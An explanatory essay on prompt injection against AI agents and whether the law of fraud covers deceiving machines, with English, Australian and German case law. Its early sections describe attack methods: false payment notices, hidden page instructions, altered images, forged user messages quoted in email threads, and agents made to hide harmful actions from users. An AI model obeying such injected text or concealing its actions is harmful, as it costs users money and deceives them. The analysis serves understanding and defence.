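# Deceiving machines in law, and what it means for prompt injection against AI agents

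## What is prompt injection, and why does the law ask whether a machine can be deceived?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to write, answer questions and operate other programs. The attacker supplies input that makes the model follow instructions from someone not entitled to give them. If the model only chats, the harm may be limited to a false or embarrassing answer. An AI agent, however, carries out tasks by taking actions such as browsing, sending messages or making payments, with limited human supervision. An attacker who redirects an agent can make it send money to a thief.

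Courts have faced a version of this problem with vending machines. Someone who uses a worthless metal disc to get a drink hasn't lied to anyone in the usual sense, and courts have had to decide whether that person has committed fraud, theft, some other offence or none. The classic crime of fraud is getting property by making another person believe something false, and a vending machine has no beliefs. Whether an AI agent is in the same position matters to prosecutors, and at least as much to the agent's user, its supplier, the bank and the insurer, because one of them will usually bear the loss when nobody can find the attacker.

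### How an agent works, and how an attacker redirects it

An agent runs in a loop. The developer that built the model, or the deployer (the business that uses the agent or offers it to users), writes standing instructions, and the user types a task. The software passes both to the language model as text. The model produces more text, some of which the software treats as a command, such as to open a page, read an inbox or press a button. The software carries out the command and adds the result, such as the words on the page or a picture of the screen, to what the model has already received, and the model then produces the next command. The agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser works this way, viewing pages, clicking and typing inside the user's own browser, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

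Prompt injection becomes possible when the web page is added to the rest of the model's input. A language model receives one sequence of words and word fragments and computes what should come next. Developers mark which passages come from the user and which from outside, and they train the model to give outside text no authority, but this training produces only a strong tendency to do so. Older software can separate commands from outside text more reliably. For example, a programmer can send a database command and the words a visitor types into a search box by separate routes, so that the database never executes the visitor's words. Engineers can build some separation of this kind around a language model too, by cutting the agent off from outside content. But *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) points out that this greatly limits what the agent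 can do, because an agent has to act on what it reads. For example, a shopping agent that ignored everything on the seller's page could not buy anything.

Researchers divide the attacks by route. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model, as when a customer tries to talk a shop's chatbot out of its instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the input in material that the model will read while working for somebody else. The attacker needs no access to the conversation between user and agent. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker only needs to place content in a web page, email, document or database record that the agent will retrieve. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adds advertisements and page scripts to the list. In a test by OpenAI, the attacker put a malicious email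 in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation.

Indirect injection raises the harder legal questions. The attacker and the victim never exchange a word.

### Three ways to lose $5,000

Suppose a household has a shopping agent that may spend up to $5,000. It asks the agent to order kitchen appliances from a seller the household has used before, but the whole $5,000 goes to a stranger. This can happen in at least three ways.

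In one version, a page falsely announces that the seller's bank account has changed, and the agent pays into the new account. This is a false statement, meaning input that asserts something untrue. In another, the page contains an instruction to make a payment, in text that no human visitor would notice. This is a planted instruction, which tells the agent to do something but asserts no fact. In a third, the attacker alters a product photograph so slightly that a person sees only an oven, but the altered pixels make the agent press "pay". This is a perturbation, a change that means nothing to a person but alters what the model does.

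There is evidence for all three, though not in equal amounts. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an emailed request for a travel refund that claims a department head has approved it. The request itself is ordinary, and the danger is that the claim may be false. For planted instructions, Khanna's essay on cybercrime law, *Ignore Prior Instructions*, cites an example that security researchers found in circulation, a PayPal link with full directions for a $5,000 transaction. Khanna does not report any agent obeying it. Perturbations have a longer record in laboratory research than in real attacks. Some automated attack tools append strings of nonsense characters that shift a model's behaviour, and several research groups have extended injection to images. Nonsense strings that work on one model often fail on another, which makes them less attractive to a thief who does not know which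 agent will visit.

Real attacks also mix orders with falsehoods. An order in a web page may carry a false label suggesting that it comes from the system's operator. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian go further and treat many familiar planted instructions as disguised false claims about who is speaking or what the user has authorised. A court that took the same view would find it much easier to call those instructions lies.

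### How often the attacks work

How often prompt injection succeeds depends on the model, the attacker's skill and, above all, the number of tries. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To win, an entrant had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also keep any sign of it out of the agent's final message to the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants could read the conversation beforehand and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound rather than an estimate of real-world frequency.

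It is an upper bound only for attackers of roughly that skill. OpenAI later rebuilt the competition's test and ran its automated attacker, GPT-Red, on it. IT Brief UK reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants.

Agents that write and run code on a computer's command line do worse on average. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) planted instructions in the files, settings and program output that such agents meet during long tasks, and counted an attack as successful only if it influenced what the agent did or decided. Across 19 models, success rates ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%, with a mean of 19.6%. Several of those models are small or old, and the newest (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) are no longer at the frontier. On a set of especially vulnerable cases, stronger warnings in the agent's prompt cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%,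 though they made some models worse at the task itself.

Newer models are much harder to redirect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports a resistance rate of 99.79% against the company's automated indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate against direct attacks is 99.99%. The security firm Gray Swan, which hosted the public competition, also tested Astra on 1,810 attacks selected from its contests. The attacker succeeded 8.5% of the time when given 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for Sol. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, was 2.0% on Gray Swan's test after 15 attempts, and The Decoder reports that no attack on it succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

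Repeated attempts raise the success rate a great deal. Anthropic published figures in February 2026 for an agent operating a computer screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, according to VentureBeat, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and at 17.8% an attacker would almost certainly succeed within 25 tries. The observed rate is lower than that even after 200 attempts, which suggests that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and keep failing in others, however often they are repeated.

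A thief who plants text on a public page does not have to try again, because new agents keep arriving. Suppose that 10,000 shopping agents read the page and 0.21% of them fail, which is Astra's average failure rate in OpenAI's indirect tests. About 21 households would lose money, and at $5,000 each the thief would take roughly $105,000. A real page might succeed far less often or somewhat more often than OpenAI's attacker, but a failure rate that sounds negligible to an engineer can still lead to many court cases.

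Agents sometimes misspend money even when no one has attacked them. In workplace tests made deliberately confusing with ambiguous instructions and lookalike records, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of cases, and in 4.3% when it had a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. So a household that finds $5,000 missing may first have to prove that someone attacked its agent.

### Whether anyone can cure it

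OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams and social engineering, which manipulate people into giving up money or secrets. The company said the nature of the attack makes firm guarantees difficult. It planned to keep finding new attacks with an automated attacker and retraining the agent against them, which should make attacks rarer and more expensive.

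Opus 5's zero failures in 129 scenarios are the best evidence on the other side. This is good evidence, but not a guarantee. If we treat the scenarios as independent trials, zero failures is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. The scenarios can also include only attacks that someone has already thought of.

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that judges whether a flow of information is proper by who sends it, to whom, about whom, and under what authority. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argued in May 2026 that an agent's actions should be judged the same way, and that an attacker's job is to misrepresent one of those facts so that a forbidden action looks proper.

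The experiments used an email assistant that could read and send messages, and 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. One version included a claim that someone had already authorised the assistant to act, and the other did not. Two programs designed to detect injections could barely tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These programs look for the vocabulary of planted instructions, and a false claim of approval contains none. SecAlign, a model specially trained to resist injection, did worse than the model it was derived from. Although instructed only to summarise the user's mail, it replied to 88.2% of the emails containing the claim, compared with 54.0% for the original model.

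In the main test, a second model wrote attack emails for 150 scenarios and revised them based on the assistant's responses, up to 15 times in each of three separate runs. These attacks succeeded in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common trick was to quote a forged earlier message from the user inside the email thread, which the assistant then treated as the user's own words. Emails written to fool Claude Sonnet 4.6 also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

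Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian draw an impossibility argument from this. A notice that the seller has changed banks may be real, in which case the agent should pay the new account, or a thief may have written it. If the two cases look identical to the agent, it must pay with the same probability *p* in both. It therefore falls for the fraud with probability *p* and refuses the honest seller with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates add up to one, so reducing the first raises the second.

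The proof is sound, but it applies only when such indistinguishable pairs exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it does not show they always will. If the household's agent can check the new account number with the seller over a channel that the thief does not control, the two situations no longer look alike and the dilemma goes away. The "always" in their title depends on a further, informal claim that attackers can invent new contexts faster than anyone can build ways to check them.

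That claim is most persuasive for false statements. It is weaker for an order hidden in a web page, which an agent seldom has a good reason to obey, and it barely applies to the altered photograph, where the defect is in the model's perception. Recent evidence loosely fits this reading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes the model as the company's most robust to date on an outside test of indirect injection. In a separate audit, the same model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 had. Training may be making agents better at resisting planted instructions while leaving them open to plain lies, which the law of fraud was made to address.

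### What fraud requires, and whose mind it requires

If a human buyer had read the notice about the seller's account and paid, few lawyers would hesitate to call it fraud. The usual elements are a false representation (a statement of fact or law, express or implied), a victim who is mistaken because of it, a transfer of property the victim makes because of that mistake, a resulting loss, and dishonest intent by the person who made the representation. Legal systems word these differently, and some require fewer of them, for instance by punishing the lie whether or not anyone believes it.

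Bank records will prove the transfer and the loss. Dishonest intent requires a human mind, but that mind is the attacker's, and setting out to rob a household through its software is still dishonest. The difficult elements are the victim's mistake and the causal link between that mistake and the payment, because both concern what happens in a person's head. The representation may also be difficult to establish if a court holds that a statement must be made to a person.

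Fraud came to depend on a mistaken mind because the victim hands over the property willingly, and the wrong lies in how the fraudster got them to agree. A thief, by contrast, takes property without the owner's consent. A machine that pays out neither refuses consent nor gives it under a false belief. It does what its owner set it up to do when it receives certain input, so getting it to pay out may be neither theft nor fraud.

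It is unclear whether anyone was mistaken when the $5,000 left. The agent processed a false notice, but whether that counts as believing it is an open question. The household never saw the page. It may well be misled afterwards if the agent reports that the order went through as planned, which is the kind of concealment the competition entrants had to achieve. But that mistake cannot have caused the transfer, because the money had already gone. OpenAI says that its agents are designed to ask for confirmation before consequential steps such as completing a purchase. If the agent does ask, the screen shows the familiar seller's name beside the thief's account number, and someone in the household taps "yes", then the thief has deceived a person in the ordinary way. The same false notice could therefore be a clear fraud or a doubtful one depending on a setting in the product.

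A prosecutor runs into difficulty one step earlier with the hidden order and the altered photograph, in proving there was a representation. "Pay this account" is neither true nor false, so a court would have to read in an implied representation, perhaps that the order comes from someone entitled to give it. An implied representation is even harder to find in the photograph, because the altered pixels contain no statement.

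Other branches of law avoid some of these problems but have their own. Theft does not require a lie or a mistaken victim, so it seems to fit all three versions of the example. But the household gave its agent the power to pay, and the attacker will argue that the owner therefore consented to the transfer. In some countries, theft also covers only physical things, which excludes a bank balance. Hacking offences generally depend on authorisation, meaning permission to use a computer, and Khanna argues that someone who plants text in their own web page has not entered anyone's system.

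Civil deceit is a private claim for compensation, so the household could sue without waiting for a prosecutor. It would have to show reliance, meaning that the false representation influenced what it did. But the household only gave its agent a task, and it did so before the agent read the page. Its claim therefore depends on whether a court will treat the agent's response to the page as the household's own.

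## How did English and Australian law treat people who tricked machines?

English courts first treated the tricking of a machine as theft. In *R v Hands* (1887), the prisoners were charged with larceny, the older name for theft, after taking a cigarette from an "automatic box". The box pushed out a cigarette when a customer inserted a penny and pressed a knob, and the prisoners used a worthless piece of metal instead of a penny. *Defrauding a Robot Circa 1887* (Grimmelmann, 2015) reprints the brief reasoning of Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, who held that the prisoners committed larceny because they used fraudulent means to make the cigarette come out and then took it.

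Lord Coleridge did not discuss the owner's consent, which a defence lawyer would raise. The UK's *Larceny Act 1916* later defined stealing as taking "without the consent of the owner", and the owner of the box had put it there to hand out cigarettes. The usual answer is that the owner consented in advance to give a cigarette only to someone who paid a penny. The mechanism could not tell the metal from a penny, so it released a cigarette in a case that the owner's consent did not cover. On this view, only the owner's state of mind matters, and the owner had set the condition before the prisoners arrived, so it makes no difference whether the machine believed anything.

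The argument works well when the condition is as simple as paying a penny for a cigarette. It also applies only if the person takes property, and a court could not call a journey, a parking space or a film property when someone tricks a machine to get it.

### The deception offences and the missing mind

The Theft Act 1968 replaced larceny and created separate offences of obtaining things by deception. The committee that designed it chose "deception" over the older "false pretence" to direct attention to the effect on the victim's mind, though it did not expect the change to make much practical difference. According to the Law Commission's *Fraud* (2002), a report by the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, the prosecution had to show that the accused had made someone believe something false, and that this belief was at least one reason the person gave something up.

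When a human was present, courts needed very little to find a deception. In *DPP v Ray* (1974), a diner finished a meal, decided not to pay, and sat at the table until the waiter went into the kitchen. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held by a bare majority that the diner had deceived the waiter by staying seated, because this gave the false impression that he meant to pay. Lord Morris also said that a deception requires a person who has been deceived.

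In *Davies v Flackett* (1973), a driver left an unattended car park without paying after someone lifted the exit barrier by hand. The prosecution charged the driver with obtaining a financial advantage by deception, but the charge failed. A published summary of the case reports the view that a machine has no mind and so cannot be deceived, but adds that the position might be different under the Theft Acts. Because that remark leaves the point open, it cannot bind later courts. The facts were also a poor test of the question, since nobody had put a false coin or ticket into the barrier.

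With payment cards, the requirement could cause trouble even when a human was at the till. Banks promised to pay shops for purchases on guaranteed cards, including stolen ones, so shop staff had little reason to wonder whether a customer was entitled to use the card. In *Charles* (1977) and *Lambie* (1982), the House of Lords held that the customer had still deceived the shop, because an honest shop would have refused the card had it known the truth. The Law Commission reported that lawyers widely thought this reasoning artificial. In *The Fraud Act 2006: Has It Had Any Impact?*, one practitioner describes the defence lawyers' trick of cross-examining victims until they admitted that they had given the matter no thought.

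The second case that lawyers cite on machines is *Holmes v Governor of Brixton Prison* (2004). Germany wanted Matthew Holmes extradited on suspicion of deception, and Holmes argued that the alleged conduct would not have been a crime in England. The English offence at issue was obtaining a money transfer by deception, which Parliament had created in 1996 because of a mortgage fraud case, *R v Preddy*. When a lender transfers money, its own balance falls and the borrower's bank credits the borrower with a new balance. The new balance never belonged to the lender, so the House of Lords held in *Preddy* that the borrower had not obtained "property belonging to another". The 1996 offence covered such transfers, but it still required a deception.

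The ruling in *Holmes* was about the meaning of the word "credit", according to the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association's case note, *Matthew Darren Holmes v (1) Governor of Brixton Prison* (2004). The court held that a bank has not credited an account while it keeps a reservation on the money until it has confirmed the transfer. Lawyers cite the case for its remark that a machine has no mind to deceive. Because the ruling was on a different point, that remark was probably an aside, which later courts could follow but did not have to.

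By then the Law Commission had stated without qualification that nobody can deceive a machine, because a machine cannot believe anything. Someone who got property by tricking a machine could usually be convicted of theft instead, and theft had become easier to prove. The 1968 Act required proof that the accused had dishonestly "appropriated" property, and the House of Lords held in *Gomez* (1993) and *Hinks* (2001) that a person can appropriate property even when the owner consents to the taking. English prosecutors therefore no longer needed the argument about conditional consent. But getting a service by tricking a machine might not be an offence at all. The Commission's example was someone who pays an internet provider by typing another person's card details into its website.

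### A machine clause that failed, and the Computer Misuse Act

Parliament had already tried a partial remedy in section 10(3) of the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981. Forgery means making a false document, or "instrument", so that somebody will accept it as genuine. The section extended this to making a machine respond to the instrument as if it were genuine. It closely resembles a deeming clause, which treats input to a machine as if it were a representation made to a person.

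Prosecutors relied on it in *R v Gold and Schifreen*. Two journalists, Steve Gold and Robert Schifreen, had used other people's identification numbers and passwords to enter Prestel, British Telecom's dial-up information service. A jury convicted them of forgery, but the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions, and the House of Lords upheld that decision in 1988.

The prosecution failed despite the machine clause because the Act still required a false instrument. Its definition of an instrument included discs, tapes and other devices on which information is "recorded or stored". Prosecutors argued that the instrument was the part of Prestel's memory that held the number and password while the system checked them. The House of Lords held that recording or storing means keeping information for some appreciable time, and Prestel held these details only for a moment before erasing them. This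 holding was binding because it decided the case. The judges also thought that forgery law had never been meant for this kind of conduct, and that Parliament should decide whether to make it a crime.

In 1989 the Law Commission recommended new offences, and Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990. Its basic offence covers a person who makes a computer do something in order to get access to programs or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The prosecution does not have to prove that a mind was deceived or that a document was false. Section 3 of the Act, a separate offence, covered some lies told to computers. According to LCCSA's *Yarimaka v Governor of HM Prison Brixton* (2002), the court held that causing a computer to record that information came from A, when it came from B, affects the reliability of that information within the meaning of the section. Whether these offences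 cover prompt injection depends on what counts as permission, which is a separate problem from deception.

### Why the Law Commission rejected a machine clause

In 2000 the Commission had itself circulated an informal paper proposing a general deception offence, with "deception" extended to cover machines. The responses persuaded it that the extension was artificial and likely to cause difficulty in ordinary cases where the victim is human. In an earlier consultation, the banks' payment clearing association had said that "deeming" a machine to have been deceived was a needless fiction that would confuse juries. Of the 28 responses on this issue in that consultation, only one, from the civil liberties group Liberty, opposed a new theft-like offence. Liberty thought that there was nearly always a deceived human somewhere, but the Commission replied that this was no longer true.

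In its main argument, the Commission compared two people who steal from a vending machine, one by putting a foreign coin in the slot and the other by opening the machine with a screwdriver. It said it would be absurd to treat them differently because the first had made a "misrepresentation" to the machine. Similarly, it hardly matters whether someone gets into a subscription website with a borrowed password or finds a way around the password screen, because the wrong lies in taking something valuable without paying for it.

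The Commission therefore recommended a new offence of obtaining services dishonestly, which would not require deception, alongside a general offence of fraud. It conceded in a footnote that false information given to a machine might count as a misrepresentation even though it deceived nobody. It called the question "somewhat academic", because prosecutors would use the services offence anyway.

The government adopted most of the scheme but added a machine clause to the fraud offence. According to the Home Office's explanatory notes to the *Fraud Act 2006* (2006), it was doubtful whether anyone could make a representation to a machine, and the government wanted to be sure that typing a number into a chip-and-PIN terminal could be fraud. The government also thought that singling out modern technology would be artificial, because a false letter that enters the postal system and never reaches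 a reader raises the same problem as a false entry in a computer.

The Commission was right about the wrong done to the vending machine's owner, but its answer relied on theft and the services offence to cover every case that mattered, and some cases were awkward. A thief who lies to a bank's computer wants money, which is not a service, and *Preddy* had shown how badly property law could fit a bank transfer. Theft also carries a lower maximum sentence than fraud and is not complete until something has been taken, whereas the machine clause let prosecutors charge the lie itself.

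### Section 2(5), phrase by phrase

Section 2 of the UK's *Fraud Act 2006* makes it an offence to dishonestly make a false representation, intending to use it to gain money or other property, or to cause someone else a loss or a risk of loss. Under subsection (5), a court may treat a representation as made when someone submits it, or anything implying it, to a system or device that handles communications, even if no human takes part.

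Parliament wrote that such a representation "may be regarded" as made, rather than that it "is made", so a defendant could argue that the court has a choice. Prosecutors treat the point as settled. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Fraud Act 2006*, says that a representation can be made to a machine, such as a cash machine, voice-activated software on a telephone line or a supermarket's website.

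The words "it (or anything implying it)" matter more. "It" refers to a representation, which in this section of the Act can also be a statement about somebody's state of mind. A PIN is four digits and is neither true nor false, but a person who enters it implies that they are entitled to use the card. So the clause covers implied statements. Like the forgery clause in *Gold and Schifreen*, it removes the need for a human recipient but leaves the rest of the offence in place, so there must still be a stated or implied representation. That requirement will be important for planted instructions.

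In their article *The Fraud Act 2006*, the law lecturers Johnson and Rogers argue that a person who has typed a false email with dishonest intent may already have committed the offence before sending it. They reason that a computer is a device for conveying communications, so typing the email may count as "submitting" a representation. That reading is possible but strained, since we do not usually say that someone has submitted a letter while still drafting it. The prosecutors' guidance suggests that it may not matter whether a false letter found in a search was ever sent, yet it also requires evidence that the defendant communicated the representation to a person or a machine.

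The phrase "system or device" is broad, but it covers only those "designed to receive, convey or respond to communications". An email server clearly qualifies, and so does the postal service, which the Home Office had in mind. A coin slot is a less clear case, because a court might say that it responds to the size and weight of metal and that nobody communicates with it. A modern prosecutor of the *Hands* prisoners could avoid that argument by charging theft.

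The subsection begins "For the purposes of this section", so it does not change the civil law of deceit. The High Court heard a civil deceit case involving a deceived computer system in *Renault v Fleetpro* (2007).

### Fraud without a deceived victim

Subsection (5) would have achieved little under the old offences, because a court that accepted that a machine could be lied to would still have had to ask whether the machine believed the lie. Section 2 removed that question for both humans and machines. According to the Home Office's notes, it does not matter whether a merchant who accepts a misused card is deceived. A person can commit the offence even if nobody believes the statement, acts on it or loses anything, and the maximum sentence is ten years' imprisonment whether or not the plan works.

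The false statement need not cause a gain or loss, but the defendant must intend to profit or make someone else lose by making it. The Law Commission recognised that someone who used a payment card while slightly over the credit limit might honestly believe that the shop would not care, and so might not intend the implied statement of authority to achieve anything. The Commission accepted that such people would escape liability. Someone who enters a stolen PIN into a cash machine has no such excuse, because they know the machine will pay out only if it receives the right number.

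Johnson and Rogers object that the offence has become too wide. A stallholder who calls potatoes "local" while suspecting that they are not, or a job applicant who invents some charity work, may have done everything the offence requires except act dishonestly. Their only protection is then the jury's view of dishonesty, and the test for that has since become stricter for defendants. In 2006 a jury had to be sure the defendant realised that ordinary people would consider the conduct dishonest. Under *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017), which the Court of Appeal adopted in *Barton and Booth* (2020), jurors decide what the defendant knew or believed and then apply the standards of ordinary decent people themselves. This change strengthens the objection for the stallholder, but the objection hardly helps someone who lies to a machine to empty a bank account.

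Section 11 contains the services offence that the Commission wanted. Unlike the offence in section 2, it requires the defendant to actually obtain something, in this case a service. The defendant must do so by a dishonest act, knowing that the service is or might be chargeable and intending not to pay in full. Doing nothing is not enough, so a passenger who stays on a boat after an announcement that non-payers must leave does not commit the offence, although the Commission thought that this might count as fraud. The maximum sentence is five years.

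The examples in the Home Office's notes show that the section 11 offence has little to do with deception. They include downloading paid data with false card details, fitting a decoder to receive satellite television without paying, and climbing a wall to watch a football match. The offence also requires an intention not to pay, which excludes some liars. For example, a parent who lies about a child's religious upbringing to get a place at a fee-paying school, and pays the fees, does not commit it. The section also would not help a household whose money has gone to a stranger, because the household was not selling a service.

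### Australia: from the bank's consent to the user's authority

In *Kennison v Daire* (1986), the High Court of Australia gave the reasoning about consent that was missing from *Hands*. A customer had closed an account with the Savings Bank of South Australia but kept the card, and used it to take $200 from a cash machine that was offline and could not check whether the account was still open. The bank had programmed the machine, when offline, to pay up to $200 to anyone with a card and the matching PIN.

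The charge was larceny, and the customer argued that the bank had consented through its own programming. The High Court disagreed, because although the bank had made the fraud easier, it had not agreed to give money to people without accounts. No employee with authority to approve this withdrawal had done so, and no rule of law required the court to treat the machine as such an employee. This reasoning decided the appeal and was binding on other Australian courts. Earlier in the case, in the South Australian courts, Justice O'Loughlin had said that "a machine cannot be the subject of deception". Larceny does not require deception, so the result probably did not depend on that remark, but judges in other Australian courts later approved it.

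New South Wales changed its definition of deception to cover machines. The Federal Court of Australia's *Mehl v Federal Republic of Germany* (2009) sets out the version then in force. "Deception" included an act intended to make a computer system, or a machine that works by payment or identification, give a response that the person was not authorised to cause. The current version, section 192B of the state's Crimes Act, covers conduct that actually causes such a response from any computer, machine or electronic device. The deception must be intentional or reckless, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Section 192B Crimes Act 1900*.

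The English clause, section 2(5), requires a representation and changes only who or what may receive it, while the New South Wales definition requires no statement at all. A false PIN, a command or a string of meaningless characters can count as deception if it makes the machine do something the sender has no authority to make it do. But unlike the English fraud offence, the New South Wales offence of obtaining by deception requires the offender to obtain something, such as money or a financial advantage.

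Under this definition, a court has to decide whether the conduct was "authorised", and two cases show how difficult that can be. In *Mehl*, Germany sought the extradition of a man accused of defrauding the phone company Mobilcom. Mehl and others had allegedly registered prepaid phone cards to people picked at random from telephone books, so as to keep advance commission averaging 15 euros on each bundle of phone and card. Mehl's lawyer argued that only a computer had received the false names, and that the extended definition did not help Germany's case because the contract with Mobilcom authorised Mehl to register cards. Justice Edmonds answered that the accused had registered the cards by hand, with the computer only activating them, and that nothing authorised them to register cards in the names of strangers. The judge was deciding only whether the alleged conduct would be a crime in New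 South Wales, not whether Mehl was guilty.

In *Moore v R* (2016), by contrast, the state's Court of Criminal Appeal acquitted a St George Bank customer who had kept overdrawing an account until the total exceeded $2.1 million. The trial court had convicted him and sentenced him to four years and three months, according to Criminal Defence Lawyers Australia's *Not guilty of bank fraud after overdrawing 2.1 million*. Gregoire and Nedim report in their account of the judgment that he had done nothing covert, as the bank recorded each loan, charged a fee and interest, and sent statements showing the debt. Since Moore had not deceived the bank in the ordinary sense, prosecutors had to rely on the extended definition of deception and prove that he had no authority to make the bank's computers pay. Whether he had that authority depended on the terms of the account, according to Stacks Law Firm's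 *Was the man who made a bank withdrawal of 2 million*.

*Moore* is consistent with *Kennison*, although both customers took money that the bank did not want to pay out. Kennison had no account, so no agreement entitled him to draw on the bank's money. The appeal court found that Moore's withdrawals were within what the bank had allowed on his account. In both cases the judges relied on what the machine's owner had agreed to, rather than on how the machine responded. An owner who sets generous or careless terms may therefore have authorised payments it did not want to make.

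## How did Germany, Japan and China fill the gap?

Fraud under section 263 of the German Criminal Code has the usual elements, including a victim's error. One of them, that the mistaken person give something up, comes from the courts rather than the text. The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) explained in 2001 that the offence requires a human decision, and that nobody makes one when a computer processes the data.

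English prosecutors with this problem could usually charge theft instead. That was harder in Germany, where theft does not cover a bank balance and it was doubtful whether a person "takes" banknotes that a cash machine pays out.

The BGH answered that question in 1991. The defendant had used home-made devices to collect account data and PINs at a savings bank's cash machine, copied the data onto blank cards and withdrawn about 140,000 marks in Germany and the Netherlands. The trial court convicted him of theft and computer fraud, but the BGH removed the theft conviction. It reasoned that the bank had handed over the money, because the bank had written its criteria for paying into the machine's program and each withdrawal only carried out a decision it had already made.

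In *Kennison*, the High Court of Australia had rejected much the same argument five years earlier, holding that a bank does not consent to every payment its program allows. Had that court accepted the argument, the customer would have been acquitted of that charge, whereas the BGH could uphold a conviction for another offence with a similar purpose. The BGH also left in place an older German ruling that using counterfeit money in a vending machine is theft. It said that ruling concerned simple mechanical devices and did not extend to a cash machine connected to a bank's computers.

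### The 1986 offence and its four variants

The other offence was section 263a, computer fraud, which the legislature created in an Act of 15 May 1986. Altenhain, a criminal law scholar, treats that Act as the beginning of German computer criminal law. Some trial courts had been convicting people of theft or misappropriation for misusing bank cards, but scholars disputed this approach and the legislature thought it inadequate.

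A person commits computer fraud if, intending an unlawful gain, they cause someone else a loss by influencing the result of a data processing operation. They can influence the result by designing a program incorrectly, using incorrect or incomplete data, using data without authorisation, or interfering with the processing in some other unauthorised way. "Unauthorised" here applies to using data or interfering with processing, not to entering a computer or making a payment. The maximum sentence is five years, as for ordinary fraud. Someone who writes a program whose purpose is to commit the offence faces up to three years for the preparation alone.

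The first variant covers people who change the machine's instructions. In a case the BGH decided in 2016, a consultant on protecting gaming machines from manipulation had organised a scheme to manipulate them. His son-in-law wrote one program that credited players with points although they had not played, and another that made the machine repeat a card colour so that the player could not lose. The first brought in 485,965 euros and the second more than 1.4 million. According to the BGH, a person "designs" a program even if they only lay new steps over the existing ones without altering them.

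The court also explained how the offence corresponds to fraud. The manipulation takes the place of the deception, and the influence on the computer's result takes the place of both the error and the transfer. The loss must follow directly from that result. It still does so if an employee carries out the result without checking it or having any discretion.

Most of the difficulty has come from the second and third variants, false data and unauthorised use. The fourth is a catch-all. The BGH applied it in 1994 to a man who had bought an illegally obtained copy of a slot machine's program, taken it to a pub on a portable computer, and used it to calculate when to press the button that risked his winnings. He won 105 marks. He had pressed only buttons that any player may press, and the federal prosecutor argued that this was not computer fraud, a view three regional appeal courts had taken in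 similar cases. The BGH disagreed because the machine's operator would plainly not have allowed anyone to play with a stolen program. The operator does accept the risk that a player will win through mental ability or unusual skill.

### Three readings of "unauthorised"

The term "unauthorised", read literally, could cover every breach of contract that involves a computer. German lawyers agree that the term needs narrowing and have proposed three ways to do it.

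Under one reading, which the BGH applied to the slot machine, a use is unauthorised if it contradicts what the system's operator or the other party to the contract wants. The computer-specific reading, as Safferling describes it in *Computerbetrug*, a 2026 case note, covers only people who overcome a safeguard built into the data processing. Under the third, the hypothetical clerk test, the court imagines a human doing the machine's job and considers whether the same conduct would have deceived that person.

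The choice between these readings decided a case in August 2025. A man persuaded an 82-year-old to get into his car, then said he needed money for his children's presents and his house. The frightened passenger did not want to give him any money, but handed over his bank card and PIN. Within minutes the man withdrew 20,000 euros, knowing that this was against the owner's wishes, so he would have been guilty on the first reading. The BGH held that this was not computer fraud, because he had used a genuine card and the right PIN, and the owner had given him both willingly, even if a trick had persuaded him to. Making the same withdrawal at a bank counter would not have been fraud either.

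The man could still be guilty of ordinary fraud against a human victim if he had deceived the passenger into handing over the card. The BGH sent the case back for a new trial to establish what the 82-year-old had been thinking, and told the trial court to consider attempted fraud if it could not find out.

The courts prefer the clerk for several reasons. As the BGH noted in 2001, the legislature wanted only to close the gap that computers had opened in the fraud offence. The German constitution also requires criminal offences to be definite. Critics had objected that "unauthorised" was too vague, and the BGH answered in 1991 that the parallel with fraud, which had a large body of case law, kept the word within foreseeable limits.

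Heghmanns makes a separate argument against relying on the owner's will in a 2014 case note, *Computerbetrug im automatisierten Mahnverfahren*. He points out that the owner's wishes already help to define what counts as an incorrect program or an unauthorised act, so adding them again as a limit excludes almost nothing. This is a good objection to using the owner's will to narrow the offence, though it will not matter to anyone who thinks the offence should be broad.

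### What the imaginary clerk cares about

The result of the clerk test depends on how curious the imagined bank employee is. The defendant in the 2001 case had opened accounts at four banks with a forged identity card, meaning to overdraw them and never repay. Some scholars imagined an employee who looks after all of the bank's interests. On this view, anyone who withdraws money from such an employee implies that they will repay it, so the defendant had committed computer fraud at the cash machine.

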